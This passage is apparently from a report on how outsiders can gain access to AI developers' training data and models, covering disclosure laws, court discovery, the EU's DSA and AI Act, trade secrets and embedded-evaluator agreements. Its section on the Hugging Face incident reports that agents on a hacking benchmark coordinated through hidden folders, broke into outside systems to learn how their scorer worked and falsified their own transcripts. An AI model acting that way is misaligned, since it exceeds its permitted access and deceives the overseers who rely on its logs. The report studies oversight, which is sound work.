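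How much a disclosure reveals depends on how detailed a "high-level" account of sources has to be. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic answered in broad terms and identified no particular datasets. According to Orr, OpenAI's statement lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That list would fit almost any chatbot, and it doesn't help the forum team because a public forum is one of many millions of publicly available internet sources.

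Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. xAI argues that its choice of data is a trade secret, so forcing it to publish the information takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company has appealed.

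The trade secret argument is weak against disclosures like OpenAI's, which reveal nothing a competitor could use. It would be stronger if California demanded the list of websites or datasets that an auditor needs. A final ruling for the state might therefore confirm only that it can require statements too vague to be useful. Orr doubts that longer lists would be enough, because they don't explain why a developer chose one source over another. That objection matters for a study of bias, but not for the forum team, which needs only a yes-or-no answer.

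Another California bill, AB 412, comes closer to providing one. The bill, which legislators carried over from 2025 to 2026, would let a copyright owner ask a developer whether it had used her registered works, and the developer would have to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that small developers could not afford to comply and that the largest companies would benefit. It also points out that copyright records often don't include a digital copy of the work, so a developer may have nothing to search for. Other critics argue that copyright is a federal matter. The bill would not help the forum team much, because few patients will have registered their posts and an auditor who owns no copyright could not ask.

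### Court cases as accidental audits

Outsiders have examined the training data of leading commercial models most closely in lawsuits. American courts require each side to show the other relevant evidence, a procedure called discovery. In a copyright case against an AI developer, that evidence can include the training data.

In 2024, the authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company on a procedure for inspecting its training data. Their lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secure computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but could not copy data into them or bring recording devices. For *The New York Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are computers simulated on its own servers. In November 2024, after the newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours searching for articles, OpenAI's engineers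 erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so the team had to repeat much of the work. OpenAI denied that it had destroyed evidence. The incident shows how much even a court-ordered audit depends on the company that runs the computers.

An expert could settle the forum question in an afternoon during inspections like these, by searching the data for the forum's web address and some distinctive sentences to see which posts are there. But a protective order from the judge normally limits who may see the material and restricts its use to that lawsuit. An expert who noticed the patient forum while looking for newspaper articles could not tell the forum, publish a paper about it or reuse her notes in another audit. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of restriction in 1984, when a newspaper that was a party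 to a lawsuit wanted to publish what it had learned through discovery.

The public mostly learns what judges quote in their rulings or decline to keep sealed. These disclosures have still revealed far more than developers' own statements. Filings in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that, besides Books3, Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes of data from pirate libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup's ruling disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned printed books. Journalists and researchers can ask a court to unseal such documents, but they have little chance of getting the training data itself, which usually stays on the developer's computers and never becomes part of the court's records.

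A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, and a non-profit audit team has none of its own. A large patient forum might sue, as Reddit did in 2025 when it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A patient would have to register the copyright in her posts before suing in the United States, and would need enough evidence for a judge to let the case continue. Keeping its training data secret protects a developer most at this stage, because the evidence she needs is in that data.

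### The Anthropic settlement

The authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 relied partly on a research paper in which the company said it had used the Pile. In discovery, they gained access to the company's files and found much larger pirate libraries. Alsup's fair use ruling did not protect those libraries, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

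The settlement gives other developers a particular reason to hide the names of pirate libraries, because the claims that survived concerned how Anthropic got the books. A company that bought or licensed its books has less to fear from naming them. Secrecy may not protect a developer, since Anthropic had never announced the downloads that cost it the most. But the authors had to sue first, which might have been harder if Anthropic's researchers had not mentioned the Pile.

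The settlement has mixed results for auditors. It produced a public, searchable list of the books it covers, so anyone can check whether a title was in the pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded. The list does not show which of those books Anthropic used to train a commercial model. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Destroying the files is a natural remedy for authors, but it removes evidence that a later auditor would want to examine.

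### Presuming that a developer used a work

Several legislators want to discourage developers from hiding their training data by shifting the burden of proof onto them. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would have courts presume that an AI system has used a protected work if evidence from the system's development or its answers makes this plausible, unless the developer proves otherwise. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed in 2025 that courts presume use whenever a developer has not met its transparency duties. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners demand a developer's training records through a court if they believe in good faith that it used their works. If the developer did not comply, the court would presume that it had copied the works.

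The main objection to a presumption is that developers would have to prove that they did not use a work. This is not very hard for a company that kept its training data, because it can search the data and no one else can. It would be hard for a small firm that built on another company's model and never saw the original data. A presumption might also encourage weak claims based on chance matches. The French bill partly addresses this by requiring plausible evidence, and a matched comparison like the one the forum team ran would be good evidence of that kind.

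A presumption would make such audits more valuable, because a result too weak to prove that the chatbot learned from the forum could still oblige the developer to respond. But only a patient or another rightholder could use the presumption in court, and it would not show the team what was in the training data. A developer could choose to pay instead of rebutting the presumption and keep the data closed. A developer that did rebut it would probably ask the judge for another protective order.

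## Can researchers compel a company to give access?

A lawsuit can open a developer's training data to outside experts, but only someone with a legal claim can bring one. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right of access that doesn't depend on owning anything. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. Article 40 requires the companies behind these services to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public health.

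### Public and non-public data

Article 40 contains two access rights with different conditions, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out.

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What anyone can see on the service | Non-public data that the company holds |
| Who qualifies | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation |
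| Where to apply | The company | A national regulator |
| Duty to publish results | None | Yes, free of charge |

Under both paragraphs, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the research needs. An audit firm working for a paying client will therefore rarely qualify. A freelance journalist can't use paragraph 4 unless she joins a research organisation's project. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, explains that researchers anywhere in the world can apply if they study risks in the EU.

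Researchers can sue a company that refuses to give them public data. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International public data about the upcoming German election. X challenged the order, and the election took place before the dispute ended.

### From application to access

The route to non-public data is longer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure.

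Suppose a university laboratory wants data from TikTok, whose European base is in Ireland. The laboratory applies through an online portal to the regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, in either its own country or Ireland. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides in both cases, and the other coordinator only gives an opinion. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so most applications end up with the Irish regulator.

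**Eligibility.** Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions, four of which also apply to public data. The other three are affiliation with a research organisation, a project about systemic risk and a promise to publish. The delegated act takes its definition of a research organisation from the Copyright Directive, so a non-profit evaluator that is unsure whether it can use Article 3 of that directive will also be unsure whether it qualifies for vetted access.

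The research must help to detect or understand a systemic risk in the EU, or assess what the company does to reduce one. The list of risks is broad, including harm to privacy, data protection, elections, public health and minors. A study of whether a chatbot repeats patients' posts fits easily, while a study of whether it reproduces novels fits less obviously, though an auditor could argue that infringing copies are illegal content, another listed risk.

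Applicants have to describe data they have never seen and explain why they need it. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS. Researchers may ask for data that the catalogues leave out.

The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" stating which data to provide, by when and under what conditions.

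The company may ask the coordinator to amend the request within 15 days. It can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing them would significantly weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to answer. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

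**Disputes.** A company that disagrees with the answer has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and up to 40 more to reach an agreement. The coordinator doesn't have to take part and isn't bound by the result. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the whole procedure takes 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, and court proceedings would add to that. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that a company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, with tight deadlines.

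The coordinator can send the data to the researchers or require them to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that they can't copy data from. The operator must log every access and supply enough computing power for the project. The company can't forbid standard analytical software or impose its own deletion rules unless the coordinator's request allows it. But the company may still run the computers, as OpenAI did when its engineers erased the newspapers' search results.

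### The first year of requests

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most concerned social media, and some concerned AI features. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. According to Bruns's notes, the coordinators had still approved no applications in mid-September.

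The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch has requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. Its press release, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, says it asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the summary. The press release describes only a request, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study the summaries. This probably means that AlgorithmWatch was using the procedure, not that it had the data.

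Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) give the best account of a refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for posts, reported content and TikTok's internal rules for moderators. Ireland's coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were in a language the coordinator doesn't accept. They also had not done enough to justify the amount of data, show that they could keep it secure, or explain what they would publish.

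Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had written the application like a grant proposal, but the regulator treated it as a legal request that a company might challenge in court. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible but favours large universities. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describe another problem for small teams. Funders often want to know that a project has its data, but a team without funding can seldom afford to spend months applying for it.

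Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure, and later applicants have guidance that the first ones lacked. The delay is still a serious problem for AI audits, because a developer may replace its model before the data arrive. It has also made the right weaker in practice so far than it is on paper, and an auditor who needs an answer this year can't rely on it.

### Enforcement against X and others

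The rules on public data are older, and the Commission has enforced them. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission interviewed or corresponded with more than 20 researchers and experts. The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, set data quotas too low and prohibited researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping. It did not uphold another complaint about how long access lasted.

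X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It also had to propose a plan for complying, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan. Researchers may therefore see little improvement before January 2027. In June 2025, the shopping site AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding promises about data access and other matters. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access.

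The finding on scraping is the most useful part of the X decision for independent auditors. The Copyright Directive overrides a website's ban on mining only for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. If the General Court upholds the decision, a non-profit that meets the conditions of paragraph 12 can argue that a very large platform may not use its terms to stop the non-profit from collecting public posts for research on systemic risks. That argument won't help against a small forum, because paragraph 12 applies only to services the Commission has designated as very large.

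### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots, so until recently Article 40 applied to AI only when it was part of a designated service, as with Google's AI Overviews. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source as saying that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok in X.

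ChatGPT is the only chatbot designated in its own right under the Digital Services Act. Peers's running summary, *Digital Services Act* (2026), was updated in October and lists no additions after August. A researcher therefore has no comparable claim against Anthropic for data about Claude. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI does not yet have to answer requests under Article 40.

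It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to distinguish these conversations from those that do. OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that these include the chat function.

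Paragraph 12 is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user, while a social network displays the same public post to everyone. If answers available to any member of the public count as public data, the reasoning in the X decision suggests that OpenAI could not forbid qualifying researchers from collecting them automatically. OpenAI could reply that a conversation is private until somebody shares it. Nobody has yet tested either argument.

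### Could a request reach training data?

A vetted researcher could try to request training data from OpenAI under paragraph 4. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". The delegated act gives current examples, which may change, such as users' profiles, comments, recommendations, advertising prices, tests of new features and records of moderation. The examples don't include training data or model weights, but nothing excludes them.

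There is a reasonable argument that access should include training data. The data affect what a chatbot tells millions of people about medicines or elections, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's risk assessment should consider them. If the company must assess a risk that comes from its training data, researchers have a reason to see the relevant part so they can check the assessment. Trade secrecy would affect the conditions of access, but it wouldn't automatically defeat the request.

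OpenAI would have strong objections. The examples in the delegated act all concern the running of an online service, whereas OpenAI assembled its training data before the service had any users. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, which also uses live web pages. A request for trillions of words would almost certainly fail the proportionality test. Annabell finds that platform companies already interpret "data" narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymous figures, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to do the same.

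A request for the whole collection would therefore probably fail, and the examples give even less support to a request for the model's weights. An auditor would do better to ask to search the training data for one named source, working inside a secure environment and taking out only the results. She could also ask for OpenAI's internal tests of whether the model repeats personal information, since the delegated act mentions test results. Being allowed to search the data would also give a university the lawful access it needs to rely on the Copyright Directive's research exception.

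### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies directly to AI models, but it gives officials, not researchers, the power to demand information. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, in more detail than the public summary.

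Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks the same fines as one that fails to publish its training summary. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026 and cover Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

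Academics can't start any of this on their own authority. The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risk and ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Academics on the panel therefore have some influence, but the Commission decides what to do. Other researchers can send their findings to the AI Office or to a panel member and hope for a response. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about its developer, but auditors do not.

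An academic whom the Commission appoints as an expert could get deeper access than any vetted researcher is likely to get under the DSA. But she would not have an auditor's independence, because she would be working on the Commission's question and its confidentiality rules might prevent her from publishing what she found.

### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Those rules cover only models capable enough to pose systemic risks.

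Before releasing such a model, a signatory must normally get qualified independent evaluators to test it. It can skip this external test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

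After release, signatories promise an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to its written reasoning, if it produces any. They must also provide a version with the fewest safety measures, so evaluators can see what the model can do without them. The same exception applies to similarly safe models.

The code also contains something close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. For instance, they must not deliberately misuse confidential user data and must respect the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days.

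An academic may apply to be an evaluator, and the developer has to publish its selection criteria. But the developer still chooses the evaluators, and rejected applicants have no right of appeal under the code. The code also focuses mainly on catastrophic risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. An evaluator who wanted to search the training data for patients' posts would probably not be given access to it.

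### Britain and the United States

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets British ministers make regulations that require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety, but no scheme was operating in September 2026. That month, Boutopoulou (2026) wrote in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that researchers were finding social media data harder to obtain. She is on the policy research team of a publicly funded taskforce on the subject, which has an interest in reform. The regulations would have to settle who qualifies, what they can see and who decides. They could apply to search services and to services on which users share content, and might cover a chatbot that searches the web. Research about copyright or training data would qualify only if it also concerned online safety.

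*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators.
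- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The proposals mainly concern the model and its dangers, not whose writing it was trained on. The government would choose the evaluators, and Transformer describes no procedure for academics to demand access for their own projects. Congress has considered such a procedure for social media. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first introduced in 2021, would have let researchers apply to the National Science Foundation for platform data, but it never passed.

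### The companies' objections

Companies object to compulsory access mostly on grounds of privacy, security and secrecy. The privacy objection has a precedent in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users that an academic's app had collected. Platforms told the EU that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data. This is a good answer for public posts and advertising data, but a weaker one for private messages or for health information in a training set, which the company may never have sold. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose own application failed, still think access to such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.

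Companies object that detailed information about moderation or a model's defences would help attackers if it leaked. They also fear exposing secrets to competitors, and Pierri and colleagues note that platforms have restricted their data partly to stop rival AI developers from training on it. Secure environments address much of both concerns. An auditor who can search a collection but take away only a count learns little about how the developer filtered or mixed its data. She can still learn that the collection contains a particular source, which the developer may care more about hiding from a copyright claimant than from a competitor.

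Some platforms suggested to Pierri and colleagues that researchers could instead state their hypotheses and let the company run the tests. This would protect the data, but the company could affect the answer. Pierri and colleagues cite a study of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside academics. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms because of the election and did not disclose this in the study, which made its platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. For the same reason, an auditor of a chatbot should be wary if the developer offers to search the training data for her, unless she can check which files it searched.

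### The forum team's request

The team can't currently compel the chatbot's developer to search its training data. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, the team can apply under Article 40 once OpenAI's duties begin in January 2027. It would need to qualify as a research organisation or join a university's project. It can cite the risks to privacy and public health as the systemic risks it is studying. It should ask only whether posts from the forum are in the training data and how many, and offer to do the search in a secure environment. The Irish coordinator handles OpenAI because the company's European base is in Dublin. Even if the team does all this, the coordinator might decide that training data fall outside Article 40, and the team could wait most of a year to find out.

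If any other company made the chatbot, the team itself has no right of access. It can send the matching posts to the AI Office, which can investigate but doesn't have to tell the team what it finds. Under the GDPR, a patient on the forum can also ask a developer whether it holds her personal data and request a copy. The developer may answer that it can't identify her in the training data. That answer is harder to defend if she supplies the exact text of her posts, but the team still couldn't tell from a reply to one patient how much of the forum the model had learned from.

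## What access do companies grant by agreement?

An auditor with no right to compel access can still ask for it. The developer may agree subject to conditions, usually the most important being confidentiality. Trade secret law gives the developer much of its bargaining power, but it restricts auditors less than the contracts they sign.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has value because it is secret, its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it, and people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it or have easy access to it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, has a very similar test, and nearly every state has its own version.

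The unpublished weights of a leading model easily qualify as trade secrets, because a rival that obtained them would have the finished product without paying to train it. Unpublished training methods usually qualify too. Training data is a harder case. A developer's selection and mixture of millions of web pages can be a trade secret even if anyone can read each page. The fact that the collection includes one patient forum probably isn't, since a competitor would learn little from it. Publishing a model's weights ends their secrecy, but the training data can stay secret.

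Trade secret law doesn't stop anyone from discovering a secret independently or working it out by testing a product that the company offers to the public. So an auditor who infers from a chatbot's answers that it was trained on the forum normally hasn't taken a secret unlawfully. But the number of queries can matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could lawfully get a single quote. An auditor who sends thousands of prompts to measure memorisation isn't rebuilding a competitor's product, but she should be able to explain why she needed that many.

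A contract can take this freedom away. The directive's preamble accepts terms that forbid reverse engineering unless another law prevents them, and an American appeals court enforced such a term in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The EU's Software Directive limits these terms by letting the lawful user of a copy of a program observe and test how it works, whatever the licence says. That may help an auditor who runs a downloaded model on her own computer, if a court accepts that a model is a program. It doesn't help an auditor who queries a chatbot on the company's servers, because she has no copy.

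OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Confidentiality under these contracts extends well beyond trade secrets to almost anything a tester learns about OpenAI, the tester's own work, and the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI must approve publications in writing. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality lasts two years for most information, but for trade secrets it lasts as long as they remain secret. The extract exempts information a tester develops independently, but only if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's secrets. An evaluator who has worked inside the company could therefore find it hard to prove that a later discovery came only from public sources. An organisation that wants to keep auditing the public product would be wise to leave some of its staff outside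 the agreement.

EU and US law both protect some disclosures of trade secrets in the public interest. Under the EU directive, a court must reject a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This could cover evidence that a developer unlawfully collected patients' health data, but it less clearly covers evidence that a lawful product performs badly. The US federal protection is narrower. It covers people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and doesn't extend to publication.

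These defences may not protect against a separate claim for breach of contract. The EU's Whistleblower Directive does protect people against such claims if they learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work and report them in the required way. It also covers contractors' staff, so it could protect an evaluator working inside a company.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is the best-documented example of access by agreement. OpenAI had no legal duty to invite outside investigators. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

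On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

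METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the outside investigators' account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first after they questioned how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

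The researchers found that agents left messages for one another by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

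The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They managed to falsify parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. This should worry any auditor who relies on logs. Here the researchers could partly check the transcripts against the message board.

Logs of this kind are good evidence of what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but much weaker evidence of why the models were willing to do it. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. They could not, for instance, rerun the episode with tasks that were possible to complete and see whether the agents still cheated. The seven agreed questions also excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems and the company's planned remedies. The investigators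 did not verify OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. Because the transcripts were so long, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

METR has since urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of the data to see what changes. The six-day visit allowed only some of this work.

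OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, so readers seem to have lost more evidence than findings.

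The effect of depending on an invitation is harder to measure. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A company can therefore influence a report without editing it. The investigators stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work.

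### Promises of embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, the leading developers promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Under the proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

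OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on the same day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month the company published four areas for testing and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that this was still their position on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on by 8 October.

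Stan also reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while firms new to its models must first submit their reports for its approval. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking a veto over entire reports, that it usually removes only secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. If OpenAI's new contracts reflect this, they improve on the 2025 extracts, which required written approval of every publication.

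### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Apollo Research and METR evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour, Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessment at length.

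| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, saved versions from during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks | Saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
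| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, without payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most advanced models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board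 will receive the full report and can hear complaints. Transluce writes that this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports. It can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can report the most candid evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

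In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo, one of the assessors, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

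Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public within three weeks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while they were still in talks.

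Chen's reply leaves room for broader access later. But Apollo had announced that it would assess four claims, including that models had not tried to undermine controls while OpenAI's staff were using the models. Apollo can't establish that from records of one part of one training run. The talks were continuing as of 5 December, and Apollo's main leverage was its freedom to complain.

All four projects examine how models behave and how good OpenAI's safeguards are. None examines whose writing OpenAI used for training, although some of the assessors will work with training data. An evaluator who found the patient forum in that data would still need OpenAI's permission to publish the finding if the company treated it as confidential.

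### Secrecy and independence

Developers have good reason to restrict access, because few people are qualified to evaluate models, and an evaluator who learns one company's methods could join a rival the following year. The companies have discussed having their own staff observe evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures would reduce leaks, but observers would discourage employees from speaking freely, and a ban would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

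Platforms' privacy and security objections to compulsory access also apply to access by agreement. They justify withholding raw conversations, model weights and working attack methods. But once a company has had time to fix a problem, they rarely justify concealing that its model misbehaved.

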